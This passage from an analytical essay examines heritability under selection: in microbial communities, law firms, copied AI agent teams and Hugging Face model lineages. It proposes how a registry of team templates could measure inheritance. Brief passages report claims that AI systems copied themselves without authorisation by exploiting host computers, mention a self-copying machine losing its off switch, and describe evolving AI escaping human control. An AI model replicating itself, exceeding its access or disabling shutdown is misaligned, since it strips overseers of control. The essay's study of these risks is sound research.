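When 100 cells are drawn from a community with 60 per cent Manufacturers, the standard deviation of the Manufacturer fraction is about 0.05, so many new communities start with 55 or 65 per cent instead of 60. A community that starts with more cells makes more product, and so does one with more Helpers, because the by-product builds up sooner. Either may win for that reason, but the breeder dilutes the winner's offspring to the same target mass as every other community's, so they don't inherit the advantage. In one simulated round, the community with the highest production had a below-median f_P.

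Sampling can also break up a combination. A species that makes up 1 per cent of the parent will be missing from 37 per cent of 100-cell samples (0.99¹⁰⁰). In an example from Xie and colleagues, half the cells of each of two species in the winning community have stopped contributing, and each new community starts with one cell of each species. Only a quarter of the new communities will then start with two contributors. If the group had one species and was founded by a single cell, half of the new groups would start with a contributor.

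Growth also reduces the resemblance between parent and offspring communities. Suppose two species start in equal numbers, and in each round one doubles six times while the other doubles five times. Even if the breeder samples perfectly, the faster species makes up 67 per cent of the community after one round, 80 per cent after two and 89 per cent after three. *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities* gives this as a general reason why groups have lower heritability than individuals, since one round of selection can cover several generations of cells that reproduce at different rates. *The success of artificial selection for collective composition* (Lee, Shou and Park, 2025) finds that whether selection for a particular composition succeeds depends on both the starting mix and the target.

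The two species in Xie and colleagues' main simulations interact in a way that prevents such a takeover. Communities move towards the same steady ratio of the two species, whatever mix they start with. Both species therefore survive, but a community with an unusually productive starting mix cannot pass that mix on.

Measurement noise hinders selection even though it does not change the communities. If an error makes a mediocre community look excellent, the breeder copies it and gets mediocre offspring. Xie and colleagues added random measurement errors with a standard deviation of 5 or 10 per cent of the initial production, and both levels interfered with selection.

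In an invented example of how these problems combine, the variance in production between communities is 25 from differences in f_P, 50 from accidents of sampling and 25 from measurement error. Only the differences in f_P pass to offspring, so the parent-offspring slope is 25/100 = 0.25. Removing the sampling accidents raises it to 25/50 = 0.5. Averaging four measurements of each community then cuts the error variance to 6.25 and raises the slope to 25/31.25 = 0.8, although the cells pass on f_P equally well in all three cases.

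Xie and colleagues simulated several remedies, such as giving every new community the same amount of each species, which a machine called a cell sorter could do.

| Communities copied | How new communities start | Effect on production |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Pipetting | Falls to zero |
| Best one, then runner-up | Pipetting | Barely improves |
| Best one, then runner-up | Pipetting, with a longer growth period | Improves |
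| Top ten, equally | Pipetting | Improves somewhat |
| Best one, then runner-up | Cell sorter | Improves to near the maximum |

The longer growth period helped because unlucky communities could catch up while lucky ones ran out of food. Copying the top ten gave communities with a high f_P and a bad start a chance to reproduce. Copying anywhere from the top 5 to the top 50 per cent worked to some extent, but copying only the top two did not. Once a cell sorter had removed most of the luck, concentrating on the very best communities worked better. With the larger measurement error, the breeder needed both the cell sorter and the wider choice of parents.

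These results may explain why smaller samples didn't respond better to selection in Swenson and colleagues' work. They had tried two sample sizes that differed by a factor of 100, expecting the smaller samples to vary more and so respond better. They suspected a butterfly effect, in which tiny initial differences lead to unpredictable outcomes. Xie and colleagues got similar failures in simulations without chaos. Small samples created more variation, but much of it wasn't heritable. The explanation remains tentative because, as *Artificially selecting microbial communities* notes, natural microbiomes contain orders of magnitude more species than the two in the simulations.

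Rebuilding communities instead of sampling them avoids much of this noise. *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities* describes an experiment on small communities of known species. The experimenters selected the communities that degraded pollutants best and recombined species to make the next set, and degradation improved. A list of species to combine is much closer to a team template than a sample of pond water is.

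### Communities that evolve a way to resemble their parents

In all these experiments, selection can work only if the trait is already somewhat heritable. Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues show in simulation that selection can also produce heritability (*Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity*, 2020). They simulated 1,000 communities of red and blue cells and selected for purple communities, meaning those with an equal mix of the two colours.

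Each community starts with 15 cells drawn at random from one parent community, and communities never mix. The cells multiply and compete for a fixed time. The 200 communities whose share of red cells is furthest from half then die. Each surviving community leaves one offspring community, and randomly chosen survivors leave additional offspring to replace those that died. Because there are only 15 founders, random sampling alone gives the share of red cells among the founders a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when the parent community is half red.

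Apart from random births and deaths, the numbers of red cells (R) and blue cells (B) change as follows:

dR/dt = r_R R (1 − a_RR R − a_RB B)

dB/dt = r_B B (1 − a_BR R − a_BB B)

The r terms are growth rates. The a terms measure crowding, so a_RB is the effect of each blue cell on red cells and a_BR is the reverse. Mutations can change the growth rates and the effects between colours, but the effects within each colour, a_RR and a_BB, stay fixed.

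At first the red cells grew faster, at a rate of 6 against 4. When communities died at random, regardless of colour, purple ones disappeared within ten generations. Under selection for purple, most communities were still far too red for the first few tens of generations. Purple survived only because chance kept producing a few better mixes and selection removed the worst. Biologists call this the *stochastic corrector*. It needs many communities and constant selection, because a purple parent cannot reliably produce purple offspring.

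As the cells evolved, their growth rates became more alike, which reduced the drift towards red. Growth rates also rose, so communities became crowded before each round ended and competition began to affect the final mix. By about generation 7,000, the average community had reached the target. At generation 9,000, almost any starting mix became nearly even as the community grew. Doulcier and colleagues call this the *developmental corrector*, because it resembles the way an embryo can reach a normal adult form despite early disturbances.

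Their analysis of the equations shows how the correction can work. The best arrangement is for blue cells to have no effect on red ones (a_RB = 0), while red cells restrain blue ones by just the right amount (a_BR = a_RR − a_BB). In the simulation a_RR is 0.8/1,500, so red cells level off at 1,500/0.8 = 1,875 whatever the blue cells do. With a_BB at 0.3/1,500, the ideal a_BR is 0.5/1,500. Setting blue growth to zero gives

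1 − 0.5 × 1,875/1,500 − 0.3 × B/1,500 = 0

so B is also 1,875. The founding mix doesn't appear in the result, provided that both colours are present and the community has time to settle.

Selection favours such interactions because a community leaves more successful descendants if its offspring are good too. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* gives an example in which one in ten offspring communities closely resembles its parent, until a mutation in one community raises the proportion to half. If each community has ten offspring, the community with the mutation leaves five good offspring instead of one, so its lineage spreads.

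When Doulcier and colleagues switched selection off, the evolved communities stayed close to purple as long as there were no new mutations. With mutations, the colour remained stable for more than 200 generations before the correction mechanism decayed. Correction doesn't evolve if communities start too small or have too little time to grow, because they never become crowded enough for interactions to matter. When the simulation excluded competition, selection could only equalise the growth rates. Each community then kept its founding mix on average, but chance deviations built up over the generations.

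Faithful heredity evolves here, but a parent-offspring slope might not show it at all. Selection for one target improves the mechanism that would make differences between communities heritable, but it also removes those differences. Once every community corrects itself to purple, the slope for colour is close to zero, as it is for teams that all share one template. The slope would show the improvement in a population whose communities have different targets. Suppose differences in target contribute 100 to the variance in colour and chance contributes another 100, so the expected slope is 0.5. If correction reduces the chance part to 4, the slope rises to 100/104 = 0.96.

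### Copying a team without sampling its members

Inheritance between communities in these experiments depends on an experimenter, who keeps the communities apart and decides which ones found new communities. *Community-level evolutionary processes* (2022) therefore argues that the experiments provide only weak support for community selection in nature. This objection is weaker for agent teams, because people also decide which team templates to copy.

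An operator who copies a team template also avoids the bottleneck that affects microbial communities. A template with one planner, three coders and a reviewer produces another team with the same makeup, so no role is lost by chance and the operator needs no equivalent of a cell sorter. Prompts that work well together stay together, as the two species did in Goodnight's communities.

Sampling can still occur when offspring teams inherit a parent team's memory. If the parent has written thousands of notes and the operator gives each offspring only a short summary or the latest hundred, two offspring with otherwise identical templates may start with different parts of the parent's experience.

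Measurement noise remains a problem even when the files copy perfectly. A team may score highest because it happened to get easy tasks that week. An operator who fills every place with copies of that team is following the strategy that stalled in Xie and colleagues' simulations. While scores are noisy, she would probably do better to copy several good templates or test each one in several deployments. Once the scores are reliable, she can concentrate on the best.

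Exact copying also can't ensure that a team behaves the same way in a new setting, but something like developmental correction could help. A template might include a rule that the coordinator stops new coding whenever too many unreviewed changes pile up. In a busier company, that rule could bring the team back to its usual rate of checking, while a team without it might fall behind. Such rules should spread if an operator selects templates for steady checking across many settings. If she always uses the same easy setting, the rules would make little difference to the scores, so selection would do little to preserve them.

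## Human firms and the prediction that automated firms would copy themselves faithfully

Companies resemble agent teams more closely than jars of beetles do. Their members have roles, follow procedures and hand work to each other, and people who leave one company sometimes start a similar one. Companies also compete, and some go bankrupt, but Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that they barely evolve, because a new company inherits too little from the one it came from. Several writers now expect AI to remove that obstacle.

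### Why selection among companies may not add up

Perry Metzger argued that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. In reply, Yudkowsky asked how much pressure there is. He used the simplest form of the Price equation, which holds only if offspring inherit the trait.

Corporations compete for limited resources, sometimes fail and occasionally spin off new companies. But much of a corporation's character comes from its senior officers, and a chief executive cannot be copied into the new company. A spin-off therefore resembles its parent only loosely, and its own spin-offs resemble the original even less. Yudkowsky reasons that if companies no longer resemble their ancestors from four generations earlier, at most four generations' worth of selection can accumulate.

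DNA is copied far more accurately, with about one error per 100 million bases in each generation. A useful gene therefore lasts long enough to spread through a population, and a second gene that depends on it can then arise. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread. (The standard approximation, 2 ln(N)/s, gives this figure for a population N of 100,000 and an advantage s of 0.03.) Even if corporations copied themselves perfectly, he says, they would have had ten generations at most.

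Bankruptcy still removes bad companies, so the survivors are better on average than all the companies that were founded. Yudkowsky compares companies to stars. We see fewer of the stars that explode early, but new stars don't inherit long lives from the survivors. He thinks the complicated features of companies come mainly from the people who designed them.

A parent-offspring slope alone can't show whether a trait fades over the generations in this way. Suppose that two populations of agent teams both have a slope of 0.5 for the percentage of code changes they check. In one, templates copy perfectly, but half of the variance comes from chance in each deployment. In the other, deployments add no chance variation, but each round of editing brings a template halfway back to a standard practice of 40 per cent, give or take some random changes. The slopes on earlier ancestors are very different:

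| Slope of a team's trait on that of its | Perfect copying, variable deployments | Copies that drift halfway back |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grandparent | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Great-great-grandparent | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Suppose that in every round an operator chooses parents that check 4 percentage points more than average, and that there is enough new variation to keep doing so. With perfect copying, the average rises 2 points a round, from 40 to 60 per cent after ten rounds. If the copies drift back, it rises 2 points in the first round, 1 in the second and half a point in the third, and never passes 44 per cent.

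Complex adaptations need the kind of accumulation that perfect copying allows. Both populations respond equally well to a single round of selection, so an operator who only wants better teams next month doesn't need that accumulation. A reader commenting on the essay makes a similar point about self-copying machines, arguing that a single mutation that disables the off switch could have dramatic effects without further evolution.

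Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* goes further than Yudkowsky and argues that corporations cannot replicate at all. Companies differ widely and persistently in efficiency, yet the best ones don't clone themselves and take over industry after industry until even better offspring replace them. A bacterium's clone is hard to tell from the original, but a division that a large corporation spins off may have nothing of what made its parent successful. Many corporations can't even preserve themselves, and grow sluggish despite desperate efforts to maintain their culture.

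This inference rests on something that doesn't happen, and poor copying is only one possible explanation. A company may owe its lead to a market with no room for a second company like it. Rivals can also borrow a good idea without descending from the company that had it, as another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out. Borrowing makes unrelated companies more alike, which would hide the advantage of any one lineage. But borrowing can be slow. According to a reply to that comment, few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control after half a century of promotion.

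### What law firms inherit through their founders

Neither essay measures how closely new companies resemble old ones. Phillips's *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (2002) does so for Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996, using annual directories of lawyers to identify where each firm's founders had worked before. Of the 513 partnerships, 137 were offspring firms, meaning that at least one founder had worked at another law firm in the area within the previous three years. Of these, 19 had more than one parent firm.

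Phillips compared offspring firms with their parents on two traits, the range of legal work they did and the number of associates (junior lawyers) per partner. Firms founded by a parent's former name partners, the senior lawyers whose names a firm bears, resembled the parent more closely on both traits than firms founded by lower-ranked lawyers did (t = 9.24 for areas of practice and 6.24 for associates per partner). t values this large are very unlikely to arise by chance, but they don't measure the size of the difference. They also aren't parent-offspring slopes, so they can't be used in the breeder's equation.

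All of these firms worked in the same ten cities. If the local market alone had made offspring resemble their parents, the founder's rank should not have mattered. The effect of rank therefore suggests that founders carried something from one firm to the next, though not necessarily a way of working. Name partners deal with a firm's most important clients and may take them along when they leave. A new firm with the same clients will probably practise the same kinds of law.

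Most of the study concerns survival. Phillips estimated how various circumstances multiply a firm's failure rate, allowing for its size, the number of competitors, local unemployment and other factors. His coefficients give these multipliers:

| New firm | Compared with | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring firm in its first six years | Firm whose founders were new to law firms in the area | 0.62 times |
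| Offspring firm founded by a former name partner | Offspring firm founded by a former associate | 0.44 times |
| Offspring firm whose parent had recently failed | Offspring firm of any other parent | 2.3 times |
| Offspring firm with several parents | Offspring firm with one parent | 2.4 times |
| Branch of a San Francisco firm | Firm that was not a branch | 1.5 times |

The higher failure rate among the offspring of failed parents is the closest result to a heritable difference in fitness. Phillips considered whether the founders' departure had damaged both firms. In that case the offspring should have been most at risk when they were young, and they weren't. But parent and offspring may have shared clients who were in trouble, which could also explain the result.

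Two results suggest that founders may have passed on working habits as well as clients. First, firms with several parents failed more often than firms with one, perhaps because their founders had to reconcile different ways of running a firm. If these firms had inherited only contacts and reputation, they should have done better. This evidence is weak, since it rests on 19 firms and is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Second, a large parent helped the firms of lower-ranked founders but not those of name partners. Phillips suggests that senior lawyers from large firms bring procedures that don't suit a small one.

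Reproducing also puts law firms at risk. When members left to found a new firm, the parent's failure rate rose about fourfold and, on the fitted line, took about 14 years to return to normal. Copying an AI team's template, by contrast, takes no members away from the parent team.

Inheritance among organisations is hard to measure partly because it is hard to decide what counts as one organisation and what counts as its offspring. In *The Evolutionary Biology of Ourselves*, Lipo and Madsen describe a similar problem in archaeology, where a theory of selection among whole societies lacked units that researchers could measure. Agent teams avoid much of this problem if someone records each team's parentage.

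Chains of shops and restaurants seem to copy themselves much better than law firms do, since a chain can open hundreds of outlets from one manual. But if each new outlet follows the chain's current manual, no older outlet is its parent. A good outlet's local habits are then lost when it closes, unless head office adds them to the manual. So selection among the outlets of one chain would achieve little, however exact the copying. The same would be true of agent teams in a company that starts every team from the same master template.

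### Copying whole teams

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) quotes Gwern's argument and replies that automated firms could copy themselves faithfully, which human firms can't do. He imagines companies staffed entirely by future AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. Such a company could copy its best engineer, including the skill and judgment that nobody has written down. It could also copy a whole group that works well together. A software equivalent of the early SpaceX staff, one of Patel's examples, could work on a thousand projects at once.

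This would be second-kind selection on teams. Patel assumes, without offering measurements, that a copied team would perform much as the original did. He gives a 25 per cent probability that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

Exact copying alone would leave these firms with identical teams and no differences to select among. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to prevent selection in self-copying machines by encrypting their instructions, so that one wrong bit scrambles the whole text. For selection to act on Patel's teams, someone would have to vary them as well as copy them. Patel raises the possibility that a firm's departments could evolve, with those that perform well getting more money and computing power.

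But he also expects a central AI to absorb what its copies learn and send out new copies with that knowledge. That would make the teams more alike, so the firm might improve very quickly while the parent-offspring slope among its teams fell.

According to Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), a combination of humans and AI would form a lineage of parents and offspring only if the combination itself reproduced and each new combination inherited traits from particular earlier ones. An AI system that a company keeps retraining may improve for years and change how people live, but it has no offspring. In an example from Rainey's earlier article, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, society gives every child an AI system derived from those the child's parents used, and this rule of transmission matters more than the device.

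By this standard, businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey thinks this could change if companies stored their routines, knowledge, training methods and decision structures in portable AI systems. A copy of such a system could recruit people in a new place and build a company like the first. He expects these companies to favour people who comply with the AI's routines.

Schönfeldt (2026) makes the same case in a short abstract, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. Most organisations don't replicate regularly, Schönfeldt argues, because training people and transferring a structure take a lot of resources. AI agents could copy the structure and knowledge, and the new organisation would hire and train people wherever it still needed them.

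These two arguments are not independent, because Rainey thanks Schönfeldt for ideas about business structures and Schönfeldt builds on Rainey's article. Neither author measures anything. Rainey calls the analysis of humans and AI speculative, and Schönfeldt describes the results of a theoretical analysis as preliminary.

An organisation with both AI agents and human staff would copy the agents' files but not the staff. Suppose that 60 per cent of the variance in some trait comes from the files and 40 per cent from the staff, and that the two parts simply add up. If each copy hires its staff at random, the expected slope of the regression of copies on parents is 0.6. Hiring people who follow the AI's routines closely would raise the slope by reducing the variance that comes from staff.

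### Copying what a team has learned

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) warns that current trends may soon produce AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and people lose control. An operator who scores team templates and copies the best ones fits the breeder scenario.

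The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which was involved in the work, adds in a summary that evolvable AI could inherit "acquired" traits. An animal's genes don't pass on what it learned during its life, but copies of an agent team can inherit the lessons saved in its prompts or notes. Such systems could also improve by design, without waiting for a useful random mutation.

Copying the lessons that teams save would make their traits more heritable. When templates and deployments each contribute 100 to the variance in a trait, offspring that start from their parents' original files have an expected slope of 0.5, as in the earlier examples. Now suppose that half of the variance between deployments comes from lessons that teams learn and save. Offspring that start from the saved files inherit both the template and these lessons, which together account for 150 of the total variance of 200,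 so the slope rises to 0.75. Repeatability, which an experimenter would measure by restarting the original templates, is still 0.5, so it underestimates how much these offspring inherit.

A steeper slope does not always mean better offspring, because a team may draw the wrong lesson from a lucky week or apply what it learned about one customer's habits to another customer. If most teams learn the same useful lesson, the average improves through transmission bias, whichever teams the operator copies. Yudkowsky's view of companies could then hold for agent teams too, with most improvement coming from deliberate changes and little from choosing among the results.

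In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry describes a commentary he published criticising Müller and colleagues' warning. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in host computers.

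Those cases show that AI systems can copy themselves, but not that differences between teams reappear in the teams' offspring. The reply itself states that it is not based on data. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, welcome the original warning but ask for a reproducible way to decide when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls. The parent-offspring slope would be a natural part of such a test.

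### What a copy may not receive

The strongest objection to these predictions is that a firm may succeed because of advantages that aren't in its files and that a copy starting somewhere else would lack, such as customers' trust, early entry into a market or years of experience with local conditions.

In Phillips's study, branches of San Francisco firms failed at about one and a half times the rate of other firms, even though each had an established organisation behind it. Phillips attributes this to the branches' lack of the local contacts and routines that Silicon Valley required. Head offices may also close a weak branch sooner than partners close their only firm.

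Patel concedes part of this objection. He argues that when anyone can copy labour, a firm's data and its knowledge of its industry protect it. General Motors could clone engineers as good as Tesla's and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the driving records behind it.

Suppose that the variance in profit among agent teams is 100, of which 20 comes from their templates, 60 from their customers and 20 from luck. If each offspring team gets new customers at random, the expected slope of offspring profit on parent profit is 0.2. If offspring keep their parents' customers, as founders of a new law firm sometimes keep clients from their old one, the slope is 0.8, although the templates are no better. An operator who relied on the higher slope would be tempted to copy the most profitable templates into new markets, where most of the advantage would disappear. An experiment on inheritance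 therefore has to separate the effect of a team's template from that of its setting.

Copies can also hurt each other's business. In Phillips's data, a parent firm failed at about one and a half times the normal rate after a new firm opened that covered up to a quarter of its practice areas, and at about seven times the normal rate when the new firm covered more than half. Some of the damage probably came from losing people and clients, which copying a template doesn't cause. But two teams that offer the same service still compete for the same customers. If a team does well because nobody else offers its service, later copies can inherit all its skills and still fail.

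The objection is much stronger for profit than for behaviour. A copied team might check as many code changes as its parent and still lose money because it has no customers, so checking could be highly heritable even if profit is not. An owner can copy some of a firm's history, such as customer records and logs of past faults, though a competitor usually can't. But the owner can't copy customers' trust, and two teams can't both hold the same exclusive contract.

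## Parent and child models on Hugging Face

Phillips had to work out the parentage of law firms from old directories, but AI developers often record the parentage of the models they publish. Many start with someone else's model from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, train it further, and upload the result with a tag that names the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to trace descent among 1.86 million models. The result is the largest known record of how AI systems resemble the systems they came from.

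Each of these is a single model, which could at most serve as the base model of an agent team. But researchers could apply the same methods to whole team templates, and could misread the results in the same ways.

### How the study measured resemblance

Every model on Hugging Face has metadata, a short structured text that lists details such as its licence, languages and task. Laufer and colleagues used the metadata tags that identify parent models to build family trees. IBM's granite-3.1, for example, has 146 descendants in a tree that spans five generations. Only two of the model's eighteen children have children of their own.

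Most of granite's children are *quantizations*, which store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. An *adapter* adds a small set of trained numbers to an unchanged parent, and a *merge* combines several models. When Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance, they kept only *fine-tuned* models, which somebody had trained further. They left out merges, which have several parents and so don't fit in a tree, and quantizations and adapters, which are much less likely to have children. That left 191,072 parent-child links.

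To compare two models, Laufer and colleagues treated their metadata as text. They counted how often each term appears and gave more weight to terms that few models use, a method called *TF-IDF* (term frequency-inverse document frequency). Each model then becomes a list of numbers, one for each term. The *cosine similarity* of two lists u and v is

cos(u, v) = Σ uₖvₖ / (√Σ uₖ² × √Σ vₖ²)

The similarity is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when the models share no terms. Suppose that "transformers", the name of a common software library, has a weight of 1, while "legal" and "medical" each have a weight of 4. A model tagged "transformers" and "legal" then has a similarity of 1/17, or about 0.06, to one tagged "transformers" and "medical", but about 0.97 to one tagged "legal" alone.

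Models from the same family had considerably more similar metadata than random pairs from the whole platform. Similarity decreased over generations, so parents and children were more alike than grandparents and grandchildren. Results were broadly similar across six measures, which applied three ways of comparing text to both metadata and *model cards*, the pages that document a model.

Random pairs are a weak baseline, though, because they can put a language model with an image classifier, and almost any two language models would look related by comparison. A stricter test would compare each child with its own parent and with other models of the same task and age that could have been its parent.

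### Why siblings can be more alike than parent and child

Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than either was to the parent, and concluded that changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction. Random changes alone should make siblings less alike than parent and child, because the changes in both children would separate them.

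If a parent has ten labels and each of its two children changes three of them, each child shares seven labels with the parent. If the changes are random, the siblings share about five (0.7 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.9). But if both children switch to the same permissive licence and to English only, and each changes one other label that its sibling keeps, the siblings share eight labels, the six that neither changed and the two that both changed in the same way. Each child still shares seven with the parent.

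If every child has the same chance of making the same change to a single label, siblings match each other more often than they match their parent only when that chance exceeds one half. A common direction of change is therefore not enough by itself. At 60 per cent, a child matches its parent 40 per cent of the time, and siblings match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time. At 15 per cent, the figures are 85 and 74.5 per cent respectively.

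Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in only 15 per cent of inheritances and the task in 23 per cent. Unless the changes are concentrated in certain families, these two labels can't explain why siblings are so alike, and other labels must contribute more.

One possible explanation is the tag that names the parent. Siblings share this tag and the parent lacks it, so counting it would make siblings look more alike even if nothing else about them had changed. Changes to Hugging Face's forms could have the same effect if siblings tend to be closer in date to each other than to their parent. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that such changes affect what developers report.

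Large families also dominate the sibling comparison. The 191,072 links produce about 120 million sibling pairs, which Laufer and colleagues sampled. A parent with 5,000 children would account for under 3 per cent of the links but over 10 per cent of the sibling pairs. The result may therefore describe the descendants of a few popular models better than a typical family.

### Drifts in licence, language and documentation

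Changes from parent to child models that tend to go in the same direction are a form of transmission bias. Laufer and colleagues tracked several of them across Hugging Face. For licences, they found the ordering that best fits the direction of the changes. It fits 84 per cent of all licence changes, whereas any ordering would fit only about half of random changes.

Restrictive and commercial licences mostly come early in this order, and permissive or "copyleft" licences (which require derived works to carry the same terms) mostly come later. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derived model to pass on the same agreement. When a child of a Gemma-licensed model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't require this. In the conference version of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer and colleagues add that such changes often violate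 the parent's terms.

They suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Some developers may also fill in a familiar licence without thinking about the parent's terms. Over 60 per cent of reported licences are permissive, so careless choices would often replace an unusual licence with a permissive one. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because some less common copyleft licences come after MIT in the order.

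Language tags drift towards English from parent to child models. Base models often have tags for many languages, while their descendants usually have tags for only one or a few. A developer may have trained the descendant on English text, or may simply not have listed the other languages. In either case, a model tagged only as English may still answer well in French.

On average, a child's model card is about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's and roughly half as long. The cards of about 30 per cent of derived models contain the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

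Some of that shortening may come from partial inheritance rather than transmission bias. The average counts a parent once for each child, so, like E_Ω(ΔZ) in the Price equation, it includes both effects. If the most copied models have unusually long cards, their children's cards will tend to be shorter even without transmission bias, just as very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves. Separating the two effects requires a parent-offspring slope.

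### Keeping a key without keeping its value

Another study found much higher rates of inheritance. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) compared 150,951 pairs of parent and child language models to find ways to fill in missing metadata. On average, children kept 98.2 per cent of their parents' configuration keys (the names of technical settings in a model's configuration file, such as the number of layers) and 88.4 per cent of their parents' tags.

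Both figures are based only on names, not values. If a parent's file sets the number of layers to 12 and the child's file sets it to 6, the child still counts as keeping the key. Ajibode and colleagues also removed the values from tags, so "license:mit" became "license". A child that replaces the Gemma licence with MIT therefore counts as keeping its parent's tag, although Laufer and colleagues would count the change as a mutation.

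Some of this retention is technically necessary. The standard software can't load a model without a configuration file that fits its architecture, and fine-tuning usually changes the architecture little. The child therefore needs most of the same keys, whether or not it resembles its parent in ways a user would notice.

Ajibode and colleagues examined values separately and found that 324 of 6,026 keys, or 5.4 per cent, ever had different values in a parent and its child. This count gives a rare key as much weight as a common one, so it doesn't show the percentage of pairs in which values differ. The setting for numerical precision, for instance, changed in 16.3 per cent of the pairs where it was present, counting additions and removals as changes.

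Changes in keys also tend to go in the same direction. Children often gain settings for quantization and lose settings that control text generation, such as *temperature*, which affects how randomly a model chooses words. In at least 38,165 pairs, the child gained a tag that a common training tool adds automatically. Siblings made with that tool would share the tag while their parent lacked it, so the tag could contribute to the pattern Laufer and colleagues found.

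None of this shows that children behave like their parents. A configuration file describes a model's architecture but not its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning can completely change the model's answers without changing the file. Testing whether behaviour is inherited requires running parent and child on the same tasks, which neither study did.

### Why similarity is not a slope

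We can't infer heritability from high similarity, even for labels and documentation. Suppose parent P has a model card of 12,000 characters, parent Q has one of 8,000, and each has two children.

| How developers write the new cards | Children of P | Children of Q | Parent-offspring slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cut 5,000 characters from the parent's card | 7,000 and 7,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 | 1 |
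| They all use one template | 5,000 and 5,000 | 5,000 and 5,000 | 0 |

In both cases, children's cards are on average 5,000 characters shorter than their parents', and siblings' cards are the same length. To tell the cases apart, we have to compare children of different parents. These children's cards differ by 4,000 characters in the first case, as much as their parents' cards do, but are the same length in the second.

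Laufer and colleagues have published their data, so it should be possible to estimate slopes for some traits. A licence can be scored 1 if it is permissive and 0 if it isn't. The slope is then the share of permissive licences among children of permissively licensed parents, minus the share among the other children. If the shares were 90 and 60 per cent, the slope would be 0.3.

Such a slope would cover only the links that developers record. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that over 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face lack information about their heritage. Developers who name the parent may be more careful to copy its other labels. If so, the recorded pairs would exaggerate how much models inherit in general.

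Horwitz and colleagues recover missing links between parent and child models from the models' weights. In a tree of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with the number of links between them. The researchers use extreme weights to work out which model came first, because these become more common during general training and rarer during specialised fine-tuning. No comparable statistic is known to change steadily each time a team's prompts are copied. Comparing two prompt templates can suggest that they are related, but identifying the parent usually requires knowing their dates.

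### What a registry of team templates would have to record

Many developers keep instructions for AI agents in public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site that records the date of each change. Most of these files probably don't describe teams. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites earlier research in which skills and subagents appeared in fewer than 20 per cent of repositories. A *skill* is a package of instructions, often with code, that an agent can load when needed, and a *subagent* is a helper that an agent can start.

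Skills provide the best evidence so far about how developers copy agent files. According to *GitSkills* (2026), 50.5 per cent of the skill files in a large GitHub collection are exact copies of another file in it. Developers also edit what they copy, and *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) notes that this creates links that no registry tracks. *GitSkills* does not establish how far later changes spread from one copy to another, which researchers would need to know to study inheritance.

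In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used the change logs to build a dated network of the 2,193,119 times a repository adopted a skill. A model fitted to this network ranks repositories for security review. Reviewing its top 100 would prevent 14.9 per cent of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5 per cent for reviewing the 100 repositories with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). Popularity may therefore be a poor substitute for counting a template's offspring.

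These works trace single skills. As far as is known, nobody has measured how a whole team's configuration changes when somebody copies it. Measuring this would require a registry that identifies the exact version of each parent, because the original and the copy both keep changing. GitHub records when somebody forks a repository (copies all of it), but a fork also includes the project's code, so the two teams would share an environment as well as a template. GitHub keeps no such record when developers copy only a folder.

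The registry would also need every file the agents load. Instruction files can import other files, which can import more. *AgentTorrent* (2026), a dataset of agent configuration files, follows these chains and notes files that look like configuration but that the tools don't read.

Tracking files by name can also mislead. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports 396 repositories where developers started with CLAUDE.md, an instruction file for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and later turned it into a pointer to AGENTS.md, a similar file for coding agents in general. In 337 of them, CLAUDE.md had previously held its own instructions. A registry that tracked only CLAUDE.md would show those instructions disappearing, when developers may just have moved them.

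Each registry entry should list the base model and the version of the software that runs the agents. In September 2026, Claude Code began to read AGENTS.md when a repository has no CLAUDE.md, so a team whose files hadn't changed could start following instructions it had previously ignored. Each entry should also record whether a copy received the parent team's notes and whether anyone ever ran it.

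The registry should also include templates that nobody copied and copies that somebody later deleted. If it kept only successful offspring, a poor parent with one lucky offspring would look as good as a parent whose offspring all did well.

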